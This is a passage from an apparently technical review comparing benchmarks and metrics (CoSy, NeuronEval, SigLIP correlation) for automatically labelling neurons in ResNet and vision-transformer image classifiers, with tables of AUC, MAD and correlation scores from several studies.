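The test that Oikarinen and colleagues used to choose the five methods may help to explain INVERT's loss. It was the SigLIP simulation test described earlier, which uses no raters but also scores labels by correlation. A version of Linear Explanations that draws its concepts from class labels, much as INVERT does, rose from 0.18 on the ResNet-50 to 0.27 on the ViT, while INVERT fell from 0.19 to 0.13, so the vocabulary is unlikely to be the problem. INVERT's AUC depends on how all images are ranked by activation, including the many that barely activate the neuron. Strong activations count for more in a correlation, and Linear Explanations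 fits the size of the activations. If most of the ViT's activations are small and their order is close to random, that would lower INVERT's score more.

In the same test, Network Dissection fell from 0.12 to 0.03 and MILAN from 0.09 to 0.02. These falls are weak evidence about transformers in general, because both methods are designed for a spatial map and the researchers filled one with the same value at every position. They acknowledge that this may partly explain the poor results.

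On its first run, MAIA returned no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the 100 ViT neurons, so the researchers had to run it again.

Linear Explanations has the highest score in every column. The researchers suggest that this is because it is the only method meant to explain the whole range of activations, which is also what the study measures. Two of the researchers developed the method. It also gets its concept labels from SigLIP, which the study uses to select images for the raters and to supply one of the priors, so SigLIP's errors could raise its score. With the 1% prior, its lead over the next-best method is 0.02 to 0.03, which could be due to chance.

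When Linear Explanations could use several class labels to describe a neuron, it used an average of 4.4 for the ResNet-50 and 2.0 for the ViT. Its correlations in the SigLIP test were 0.29 for the ResNet-50 and 0.32 for the ViT. Judging by this one method, the ViT's MLP units are no harder to describe than the ResNet's channels, and may be simpler.

The question raters are asked can matter more than the network. On the ResNet-50, workers who saw only top images chose DnD's label more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect's. When the score covered all activations, the two methods scored about the same on that network. The studies also differ in other ways, since Oikarinen and colleagues used only the last block and replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo in DnD with Llama 3.1 8B. But they also note that methods based on top images tend to produce labels that are too specific, and raters who see only those images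 would not notice this.

Neither of the networks that Oikarinen and colleagues studied was trained on scenes. They expect that Network Dissection and related methods might do better on Places365 networks, because Broden's concepts suit scenes. Network Dissection's higher rating on the Places365 ResNet-18 in the DnD study is consistent with this.

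## Benchmarks that test labels with generated images

Human ratings cost money for every label and require images that show the labelled concept. An image generator can produce such images for almost any label. The CoSy (Concept Synthesis) benchmark uses images generated this way, and two studies have run it on a total of eight networks.

### How CoSy scores a label

To test the label "pool table" for a neuron, CoSy takes three steps:

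1. Stable Diffusion XL, the image generator that LINE also uses, draws 50 pictures of a pool table.
2. The target network processes these pictures and a set of control images, normally the validation images of its own training dataset. CoSy records one activation per image, averaging over the grid if there is one.
3. A score compares the two sets of activations.

Kopf and colleagues use two scores. If b stands for the activations on the m generated pictures and a for those on the n control images, then

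AUC = (number of pairs with b > a) ÷ (m · n)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) ÷ (standard deviation of a)

Suppose two generated images activate a neuron at 2 and 4, and four control images activate it at 0, 0, 1 and 3. The generated image has the higher activation in seven of the eight generated-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The mean activation is 3 for the generated images and 1 for the controls, and the standard deviation of the controls is 1.41, so the MAD is (3 − 1) ÷ 1.41, or 1.41. If the second generated image had activated the neuron at 40 instead of 4, the AUC would still be 0.875, but the MAD would be 14.1.

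Neither score changes if all activations go up or down by the same amount, so a transformer coordinate doesn't score lower just because its values are often negative.

Kopf and colleagues first tested CoSy's scores on 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks. The correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a randomly chosen class name had 0.44 to 0.49. For ViT-B/16, the averages were 0.99 and 0.49. CoSy's scores can therefore separate correct labels from random ones in the transformer as well as in the convolutional networks. This is an easy test, though, because real mistakes are usually closer to the truth than a random class name.

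### Results from 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to test MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on 50 random neurons in the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran CoSy again with 100 neurons per network, leaving out MILAN and adding DnD and their own method, LINE. The table gives the average AUC from both studies.

| Network | Training dataset | MILAN, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2024 | INVERT, 2026 | DnD, 2026 | LINE, 2026 |
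|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | – | – | 0.89 | – | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | – | 0.85 | – | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
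| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | – | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | LVD-1689M (not public) | – | – | 0.76 | – | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

MILAN scores close to chance on most networks. Kopf and colleagues attribute this largely to labels such as "nothing" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly draw. They fault the labels rather than the generator, because people should be able to understand a label, and one that nobody can picture isn't much help.

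The next table shows how much the AUC changes when target networks differ only in training dataset or only in architecture. The figures after ± are standard errors, calculated from the spread of the scores across neurons.

| Method | ResNet-50: ImageNet to Places365 | ImageNet: ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | −0.03 ± 0.02 | −0.17 ± 0.03 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | +0.02 ± 0.02 | −0.13 ± 0.03 |
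| INVERT, 2024 | −0.02 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| INVERT, 2026 | −0.04 ± 0.02 | −0.09 ± 0.02 |
| DnD, 2026 | −0.01 ± 0.03 | −0.21 ± 0.03 |
| LINE, 2026 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | −0.03 ± 0.01 |

### From objects to scenes

Changing the training dataset makes little difference to any of the methods. LINE's AUC falls by 0.03, which is nearly three standard errors, so the drop is probably real, but the AUC is still high at 0.94.

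In 2026, the scores of LINE and INVERT, which relied on ImageNet's class names, fell slightly on the Places365 networks, including the ResNet-18 (by 0.04 for LINE and 0.05 for INVERT). On the ResNet-18, the score of CLIP-Dissect, which used common English words, fell by only 0.01, and that of DnD, which writes free text, rose by 0.08. In 2024, when INVERT used labelled images from Places365 itself, its score fell by only 0.02 on the ResNet-50. This suggests that ImageNet's object names are a slight handicap for labelling a scene network, although most of these differences are only about twice their standard errors.

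LINE's lead is also smallest on the Places365 networks. On the ResNet-18, LINE's advantage over CLIP-Dissect is significant for AUC (p = 0.01) but not for MAD (p = 0.15).

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training dataset, because the control images also change and, in the 2024 study, so does the instruction to the image generator. The instruction probably matters little. Kopf and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar the generated images were to real photographs of the same class, and swapping the instructions for objects and scenes changed the similarity by only 0.01.

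The same measurements also differed between datasets, which may be a larger problem. With the better instruction for each dataset, the similarity was 0.72 for ImageNet's classes but only 0.64 for those of Places365. If generated bedrooms are less realistic than generated dogs, a correct label for a bedroom neuron could score lower than a correct label for a dog neuron. But real photographs of bedrooms may also differ more from each other than photographs of one dog breed do, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the generator is bad at scenes.

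Neither study reports a test of the same network with the other dataset's control images, which would show how much they contribute.

### From ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16

Changing the architecture has a much larger effect on CLIP-Dissect, whose AUC falls by 0.17 in one study and 0.13 in the other. LINE's AUC falls by only 0.03 on the same neurons. If ViT-B/16 had far fewer neurons that anyone could name, LINE's AUC should have fallen sharply too. By this benchmark's standard, CLIP-Dissect's AUC therefore falls mostly because the method fails to find labels that exist.

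A simplified version of LINE, without the language model's search, shows where the advantage comes from. It returns whichever of the ten ImageNet class names on the starting scoreboard does best on generated pictures. It scores 0.92 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and 0.90 on ViT-B/16. INVERT also chose from ImageNet's labels, but by their AUC on real images, and scored only 0.79 on ViT-B/16. So ImageNet class names are good enough for most of these neurons, and testing them on generated pictures finds better-scoring ones than INVERT does.

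LINE's result on CoSy is less impressive than it sounds, because LINE selects its labels with nearly the same test that CoSy uses to grade them. On a test without generated images, LINE and INVERT score about the same on ViT-B/16, and CLIP-Dissect scores well below both. The evidence that CLIP-Dissect's labels are worse than the other two methods' on this transformer is therefore stronger than the evidence that LINE's are better than INVERT's.

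DnD's result on transformers is weak evidence because Zaigrajew and colleagues ran it without fixing the bug in its cropping code. They doubt that a fix would close the gap to LINE, since DnD also trails LINE on the ResNets. They may be right, but DnD trails by 0.08 to 0.20 on the ResNets and by at least 0.30 on the transformers. How well DnD would do on a transformer with the bug fixed remains unknown.

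MAD falls sharply for every method except MILAN when ViT-B/16 replaces the ResNet-50:

| Network | Training dataset | MILAN, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2024 | CLIP-Dissect, 2026 | INVERT, 2024 | INVERT, 2026 | DnD, 2026 | LINE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.42 | 3.23 | 2.16 | 1.97 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | – | – | 3.63 | – | 1.85 | 3.16 | 3.77 |
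| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −0.08 | 4.98 | 3.56 | 4.62 | 2.81 | 3.40 | 5.28 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 3.54 | 2.04 | 2.74 | 4.27 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.44 | 2.52 | – | 2.21 | – | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.12 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 2.12 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.37 | 4.59 | – | 2.70 | – | – | – |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | LVD-1689M (not public) | – | – | 1.12 | – | 0.95 | 0.47 | 2.05 |

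Even LINE's MAD drops from 5.28 to 2.12, although its AUC hardly changes. Its labels aren't necessarily worse, because MAD also depends on the spread of the control activations. The difference was reversed on output neurons, where correct class names had an average MAD of 13.1 on ViT-B/16 and 6.5 on a ResNet-18.

### Two scores for the same layer

CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 in the 2024 study and 0.87 in the 2026 study on the same layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This gap of 0.08 ± 0.02 is larger than the effect of replacing ImageNet with Places365 in either study.

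Zaigrajew and colleagues point to CLIP-Dissect's vocabulary. They had removed the class names it could choose from in 2024, to make the comparison fairer. Without the right name, a method can end up with a label that is too broad. For neuron 934 of the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE's label is "weimaraner", a dog breed, with an AUC of 0.99, while CLIP-Dissect's is "dogs", with an AUC of 0.57. Pictures of assorted dogs activate this neuron barely more than ordinary images do, so "dogs" scores low even though it isn't exactly wrong.

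The vocabulary can't explain everything, however. INVERT's AUC also fell between the studies, by 0.08 to 0.10 on each of the four networks that both tested, while CLIP-Dissect's fell by 0.03 to 0.08. But Zaigrajew and colleagues say that INVERT still had ImageNet's class names in 2026, so its AUC should have fallen little on the ImageNet networks. Most of the INVERT labels they print are broad categories such as "white goods" and "bird of prey". INVERT labels neuron 934 "retriever", with an AUC of 0.68, although "weimaraner" is an ImageNet class. The two studies may have run INVERT with different settings. They also sampled different neurons, and Kopf and colleagues don't specify which version of ResNet-50 they used.

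*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) is a third study that supports the idea that vocabulary matters. It introduces a labelling method that compares a neuron's top images with similar images that barely activate it. It also generates pictures of each label to test this method against CLIP-Dissect and others, but its control images for every network are 500 random photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

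CLIP-Dissect's average AUC in this study was 0.84 when it chose labels from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The average rose to 0.88 when the researchers added candidate labels that a vision-language model had written after seeing both kinds of images. The images and the method stayed the same, so the gain comes from the extra candidates, but its exact size is uncertain because the reported errors on these averages are about 0.07.

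The effect is clearer in the study's second measure, which is a neuron's average activation on the generated pictures as a percentage of its highest activation on the probing images. For CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50, this percentage rose from 31% to 39% with the extra labels, and the standard errors are about 2 points.

### Transformers differ from one another

In the 2024 study, CLIP-Dissect labelled one transformer about as well as the ResNet-50, although the ViT-B/16 results alone suggest that transformers are harder to label than ResNets. The transformer was DINO ViT-S/8, which is smaller than ViT-B/16 and cuts images into patches of 8 by 8 pixels. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 on both DINO ViT-S/8 and the ResNet-50, and its MAD was similar on the two networks (4.59 and 4.98).

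INVERT shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.89 on ViT-B/16 and 0.73 on DINO. Which transformer is harder to label therefore depends on the labelling method.

In 2026, CLIP-Dissect's AUC on DINOv3 was only 0.76, which is 0.19 lower than its AUC on DINO in the earlier study. DINOv3 is a larger network trained on other images, and Zaigrajew and colleagues read its neurons from a different layer. CLIP-Dissect also no longer had the class names, but its AUC fell by at most 0.08 on the four networks that both studies tested. The studies' different set-ups are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. It is unclear which of the other differences matters most.

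Convolutional networks can be hard to label too. On a DenseNet-161 trained on Places365, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers directly, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.82 and INVERT scored 0.85. Both scores are about 0.10 lower than on the Places365 ResNet-50, a larger drop than INVERT had on ViT-B/16 in the same study.

The choice of unit to label matters even within one transformer. Bouanani and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders on layer 11 of a CLIP vision transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's vector as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can label these features instead of neurons. The first autoencoder had a penalty that discouraged feature activity, and the second allowed only a fixed number of features to be active.

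With CLIP-Dissect's labels, generated pictures activated the penalised autoencoder's features at 33% of their maximum on average, and the other autoencoder's features at 53%. The averages were 31% for the ResNet-50 and 36% for a ResNet-101. The two sets of autoencoder features came from the same transformer layer, yet they differed from each other far more than the penalised features differed from the ResNet channels. This was true of every method in the study. The percentage is a rough measure because it depends on each unit's single highest activation, but these results don't support the idea that transformers are harder to label in general.

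### Lower layers

All these results come from late layers, where neurons tend to respond to objects and scenes. Kopf and colleagues also tested 50 neurons in each earlier block of the ImageNet ResNet-18. Scores were generally lower there, more noticeably for MAD than for AUC. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT had fairly high scores throughout, while MILAN and FALCON had AUCs close to 0.5.

FALCON normally labels only neurons that meet its own criteria. Just 7, 5 and 15 neurons in blocks 2, 3 and 4 did, so Kopf and colleagues switched the criteria off to have enough neurons to compare. In an extra test restricted to the neurons that met the criteria, FALCON still scored below CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

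Zaigrajew and colleagues tested lower layers in five networks, including a transformer. LINE was the only method whose average AUC stayed above 0.8 in every layer. DnD consistently scored lower, even though its crops are meant to capture small details.

A high AUC in an early layer can be misleading. Neurons there mostly respond to colours and textures, but LINE starts its search from the names of objects. If a neuron responds to yellow, pictures of a rapeseed field will activate it more than most control images, so the label "rapeseed" will get a high AUC. Kopf and colleagues show several neurons in the second block that seem to detect simple patterns but were given labels for more complex things.

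The same problem can occur in late layers. For one neuron of the Places365 ResNet-18, CLIP-Dissect returned "yellow" (AUC 0.84), INVERT "bus" (0.86) and LINE "cab" (0.57). LINE's second choice was "rapeseed". Taxis, school buses and rapeseed are often yellow, so "yellow" is probably the best description, even though "bus" scores slightly higher.

### What the generator draws

LINE's pictures of a cab activated this neuron strongly, at 2.58 on average, but CoSy's gave an AUC close to chance. Both sets came from Stable Diffusion XL, but with different prompts. The results may differ because fewer of CoSy's cabs were yellow.

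Other labels show the same kind of disagreement. For neuron 1408 of the ImageNet ResNet-50, LINE chose "organ" because the images generated for it had the highest average activation, 3.55. In CoSy, "organ" has an AUC of only 0.52, compared with 0.97 for "gong", which was LINE's second choice and CLIP-Dissect's label. "Organ" can mean a musical instrument or a body part, so LINE's and CoSy's images may have shown different things.

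All three methods shown agree on the label for one neuron of the Places365 ResNet-18. LINE returned "swim suit" (AUC 0.42), INVERT "swimsuit" (0.50) and CLIP-Dissect "swimwear" (0.29). LINE also tested "swimwear" as a summary, and the pictures for that label activated the neuron at 3.23 on average, a level that fewer than one in a hundred ordinary images reach. Three methods seem unlikely to all be wrong in the same way, so the low AUCs probably result more from CoSy's pictures than from the labels.

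Since LINE and CoSy use the same generator, LINE might also benefit from quirks of that generator that are unrelated to the labels. To check this, Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced LINE's generator with FLUX.1 and left CoSy unchanged. LINE's AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 on each of the six networks, and from 0.95 to 0.93 on average. Its AUC was still higher than that of the best competing method on every network, although CLIP-Dissect had a slightly higher MAD on the Places365 ResNet-18 (3.63 against 3.51). The shared generator therefore seems to explain only a small part of LINE's lead.

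With FLUX.1, the comparisons between networks hardly change either. LINE scores 0.95 on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 0.93 on the one trained on Places365 and 0.92 on ViT-B/16. A stricter test would also change the generator in CoSy, because images from two generators may still resemble each other more than they resemble photographs.

Chance also affects individual scores. Kopf and colleagues repeated the test with ten random seeds for the image generator and the AUC barely changed, but they tried only six output neurons, all with clear class names. Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that CoSy reuses images it has already generated and doesn't reset the generator between labels. Testing the labels in a different order can therefore change the images and the scores.

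Zaigrajew and colleagues edited real photographs instead of generating whole scenes. They used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs that activate neurons of the Places365 ResNet-50. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the matching neuron's activation almost to zero. They tried this only on neurons strongly associated with their labels. The editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other parts of the image. Some edited images also had a different resolution, which can lower the activation even if the label is wrong.

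## Whether scores from different networks can be compared

LINE's labels are about as good on ViT-B/16 as on the ImageNet ResNet-50 according to AUC, but much worse according to MAD. Which comparison is right depends on what each score measures and whether it measures the same thing on both networks.

### A common description of the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces NeuronEval, a framework that describes nearly all published tests of neuron labels in the same terms. An activation vector lists the neuron's activation on every probing image. A concept vector lists how likely each of those images is to show what the label names. A metric combines the two vectors into one score.

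The concept vector can come from annotated data, paid raters or a model such as SigLIP. If it comes from an image generator, an image counts as showing the concept when the generator made it for that label. The paper fits 18 metrics and 19 earlier studies into this scheme.

Its main example is a neuron that responds only to pets. The probing set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The dogs and the cat activate the neuron, and the other animals don't. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that show the concept. Precision is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron. (Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the neuron as a classifier for the concept.)

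| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the three activating pictures show a dog, so "dog" has a recall of 2/3. Its precision is 1 because both dog pictures activate the neuron. "Animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, because only three of the six animals activate the neuron. "Pet" has the same recall as "animal", which is too general, and the same precision as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow, but it is the only label with a perfect IoU.

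Ratings of a neuron's top images, as in the study that favoured DnD, amount to measuring recall.

### Two tests for a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues turn this example into two tests that damage the concept vector of a correct label. The missing-labels test changes each "yes" to "no" with probability one half, which is like narrowing "pet" to "dog". The extra-labels test adds "yes" entries at random until there are about twice as many, which is like broadening "pet" to "animal". A useful score should fall in both tests.

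The tests measure the share of neurons whose score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if this share exceeds 90% in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. The table gives averages over eight groups of real neurons, six from image models and two from the language model GPT-2.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
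|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC, as in CoSy and INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| AUC, with the two vectors swapped | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
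| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC summarises how precision changes as recall rises. Chance would produce a share near 50%, because random damage would raise the score about as often as it lowers it.

Because most concepts are rare, CoSy's AUC can give a nearly perfect score to a label that misses half of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to one ImageNet class, which has 50 of the 50,000 validation images, and a label covers only 25 of them. The other 25 count as images without the concept, but they make up only 0.05% of that group. If ties count as half, the AUC falls from 1 to 0.99975.

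Top-and-random sampling fails for a different reason. To save money, some studies of language models compute the correlation on a small sample, half top-activating inputs and half random ones. With 25 of each, the top inputs dominate the correlation and the score behaves much like recall. The crowd study in which people checked sampled images avoided this by correcting for the oversampling.

Random damage only roughly imitates real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced concepts with their largest subcategory in WordNet. On ViT-B/16, this lowered the correlation for every neuron, but it lowered the type of AUC that CoSy uses for only 54% of neurons, compared with 52% in the random version of the test.

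### The same metric on different networks

The averages hide differences that matter for comparing networks. This table shows the results of the missing-labels test for each group of image neurons. The bird concepts, such as wing colours, come from CUB, a set of annotated bird photographs. One group belongs to a network trained to predict these concepts, and the other consists of linear classifiers added to a CLIP transformer.

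| Neurons | AUC, as in CoSy | MAD | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, output | 21% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, last hidden layer | 47% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, Places365, output | 42% | 47% | 57% | 99% |
| ResNet-18, Places365, last hidden layer | 50% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Bird concepts, trained network | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Bird concepts, classifiers on CLIP | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

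On the bird data, AUC and MAD respond to labels that are too narrow, but they don't on ImageNet or Places365. Each bird concept appears in at least 5% of the photographs, whereas an ImageNet class appears in 0.1%. An AUC of 0.95 is therefore stronger evidence for a label on the bird data than on ImageNet.

A metric that needs a threshold can work on one network and fail on another. F1 passes on average but does badly on the output neurons of the Places365 ResNet-18. This may be due to the threshold above which an image counts as activating the neuron, which the researchers tuned separately for each metric and group of output neurons. Suppose 100 images show a bedroom, but only four images pass the threshold, all of bedrooms. F1 is then 0.077. If half the labels go missing, F1 typically falls only to about 0.074.

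The results for hidden neurons call for some caution because Oikarinen and colleagues treated the class or broader category with the highest IoU as each neuron's correct label, which gives IoU and F1 an advantage. A metric that passes the tests avoids two basic faults but isn't necessarily good.

A further test uses neurons whose concepts are known, mostly output neurons. It scores every label for every neuron and ranks all the pairs together. The result is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, which requires scores to be comparable between neurons. Averaged over ten settings, correlation reaches 0.88, cosine 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, F1 and IoU both 0.81, CoSy's version of AUC 0.76, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67. But each ranking contains neurons from a single network, so even a high result doesn't show that scores are comparable between networks.

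Cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-concept neurons, its result in this test fell from about 0.9 to under 0.05, while the other metrics' results stayed the same. Average activations differ between ReLU channels and transformer coordinates, so cosine similarity is a poor choice for comparing architectures. Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first, and is otherwise the same calculation.

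### Why CoSy uses metrics that fail

CoSy's metrics can't simply be replaced with one that passes, because its control images may contain the labelled concept without counting as examples of it. When CoSy tests "weimaraner" on an ImageNet network, the controls include 50 real weimaraners. With a metric that is sensitive to missing labels, these images would lower the score of a correct label. They hardly affect AUC and MAD, which makes those metrics suitable for generated images, but AUC and MAD also hardly change when a label is too narrow. If a neuron responded equally to all dogs, "weimaraner" would score about as high as "dog".

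High AUCs on two networks could therefore mean accurate labels on one and overly narrow labels on the other. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated images, which would measure precision, with a test of existing images, where human raters could measure recall. The two would give an F1 score. They also tried averaging both versions of AUC. The average passes with simulated neurons, and the missing-labels test gives 96% for ViT-B/16's output neurons and 89% for the ResNet-50's hidden neurons.

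NeuronEval's version of MAD leaves out the division by the controls' standard deviation. For CoSy, this doesn't change the ranking of one neuron's labels, because the controls are the same for each label. But it matters a great deal when comparing neurons or networks.

### Correct labels with different scores

Tests on output neurons show how large the effect on MAD can be. Kopf and colleagues labelled 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks, first with their correct class names and then with random ones.

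| Network | AUC, correct | AUC, random | MAD, correct | MAD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The MAD is twice as high on ViT-B/16 as on the ResNet-18, even though the labels are equally correct in every row. The higher score must come from the transformer's output neurons separating their class from the other images by more standard deviations, not from better labels.

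No conversion factor can correct for this, because CLIP-Dissect and INVERT have lower MADs on the transformer's hidden neurons than on the ResNets' hidden neurons. Halving the transformer's scores so that its output neurons match those of the ResNets would widen that gap.

How often a neuron is active also affects MAD. Take an idealised neuron that outputs 1 on images of its concept and 0 on all others, and let γ be the share of control images that activate it. The correct label then gets

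MAD = √((1 − γ) ÷ γ)

Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and both are on for every image that matches their label. A neuron that is also on for 0.1% of the control images has a MAD of 31.6, while one that is on for 5% has a MAD of only 4.4. If a scene network had more neurons for common things such as sky or grass, its average MAD would therefore be lower even with perfect labels. CoSy's AUC would differ much less between the two neurons, at 0.999 and 0.95.

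AUC is therefore steadier across networks. But LINE's averages on most networks are 0.94 to 0.97, so close to the maximum of 1 that they could miss real differences in label quality.

### Correlations for LINE and its competitors

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC and MAD fail these tests. They also scored their labels with the SigLIP simulation test, which uses correlation and needs no generated images. The table gives averages over 100 neurons per network.

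| Network | Training dataset | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | LVD-1689M (not public) | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |

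Changing the ResNet-50's training dataset from ImageNet to Places365 made little difference to any method's AUC. However, LINE's correlation score fell by more than half (0.081 to 0.036) and INVERT's fell by two thirds (0.048 to 0.016). Both drops are over five times their standard errors, calculated from the spread across neurons. The drops for DnD (0.066 to 0.057) and CLIP-Dissect could easily be noise.

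DnD also has the highest correlation on both Places365 networks, although its AUC there is well below LINE's. Its lead over LINE in correlation is fairly clear on the ResNet-50 and less clear on the ResNet-18. Over the four ResNets, DnD averages 0.058 and LINE 0.056. Zaigrajew and colleagues emphasise that LINE comes first overall, with 0.047 against DnD's 0.041, but DnD's overall average includes the two transformers, where its cropping code has a bug.

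All these correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.081 means the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the neuron's activation. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. INVERT scores 0.048 here on the ImageNet ResNet-50, but it scored 0.19 on the same kind of neuron in the crowd study's preliminary SigLIP test. The studies may have converted SigLIP's output into a concept vector in different ways, or run INVERT with different candidate labels.

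Nor does correlation remove the problem of scale. For a concept that is either present or absent, it equals

correlation = D × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the share of images that show the concept. D is the difference in mean activation between images with and without it, divided by the standard deviation of all activations. With D = 2, a concept in 5% of the images gets a correlation of 0.44 and a concept in 0.1% gets 0.06. A label for something common therefore has an advantage. SigLIP's similarities are graded and not yes-or-no, but the same tendency should apply.

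The formula also suggests why scores are low on ViT-B/16. D is closely related to MAD, and LINE's MAD on the transformer is 40% of its value on the ResNet-50, while its correlation is about a third. Both scores divide by the spread of the activations, so the lower correlation isn't independent confirmation that the transformer's labels are worse.

### Worse labels, broader concepts or a poor judge

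Scores may drop on Places365 because LINE and INVERT really label the scene network worse. The two methods tied to ImageNet's object names are also the two that clearly lose on the ResNet-50.

LINE's simplified version returns the best of the ten starting names. Its correlation is lower on the Places365 networks than on the ImageNet ones, falling from 0.077 to 0.026 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.063 to 0.041 for the ResNet-18. Adding the language model's search raises the correlation by 0.010 on both Places365 networks, but changes it by +0.004 and −0.006 on the ImageNet ones. New words seem to help most where the starting names fit least, although differences this small could be chance.

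The vocabulary can't fully explain the drop on the ResNet-50, because LINE's correlation falls only slightly on the ResNet-18 (from 0.057 to 0.051) with the same starting names. The size of the ResNet-50 drop is also uncertain. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different image generator, its correlation on that network fell from 0.065 on ImageNet to 0.035 on Places365, a drop of 0.030 instead of 0.045.

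DnD did not lose ground on the scene network as LINE did, and its scores show that labels with higher correlations exist for these neurons. LINE's drop is therefore probably not just a result of the neurons responding to broader things that are harder to name. Broad concepts could still matter, because LINE selects labels by average activation, which favours a narrow label that fits the peak. If a neuron responds to gyms in general, "weightlifting" might produce the highest average activation yet match few of the photographs that activate the neuron moderately. DnD summarises captions of whole pictures as well as crops, which may produce labels that fit more of these photographs. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that AUC and MAD are only weakly related to correlation across LINE's labels, and that a different selection rule might work better in practice.

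SigLIP's mistakes are the remaining possible explanation. They can have a large effect even on ImageNet. In the ranking test by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation scored 0.94 on ViT-B/16's output neurons with the dataset's own labels and 0.70 with SigLIP's estimates. A photograph of a scene usually contains many objects, and SigLIP may give a low similarity to a label for something in the background. That would lower the scores of object names, such as INVERT's, more than those of descriptions of the whole picture.

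A general weakness of SigLIP on scenes would have lowered all four methods' scores, but DnD's score rose on the ResNet-18. The vocabulary seems the most likely main cause, though SigLIP may add to the penalty for object names. If so, LINE and INVERT do label scene networks somewhat worse, and CoSy's AUC mostly doesn't reflect this.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

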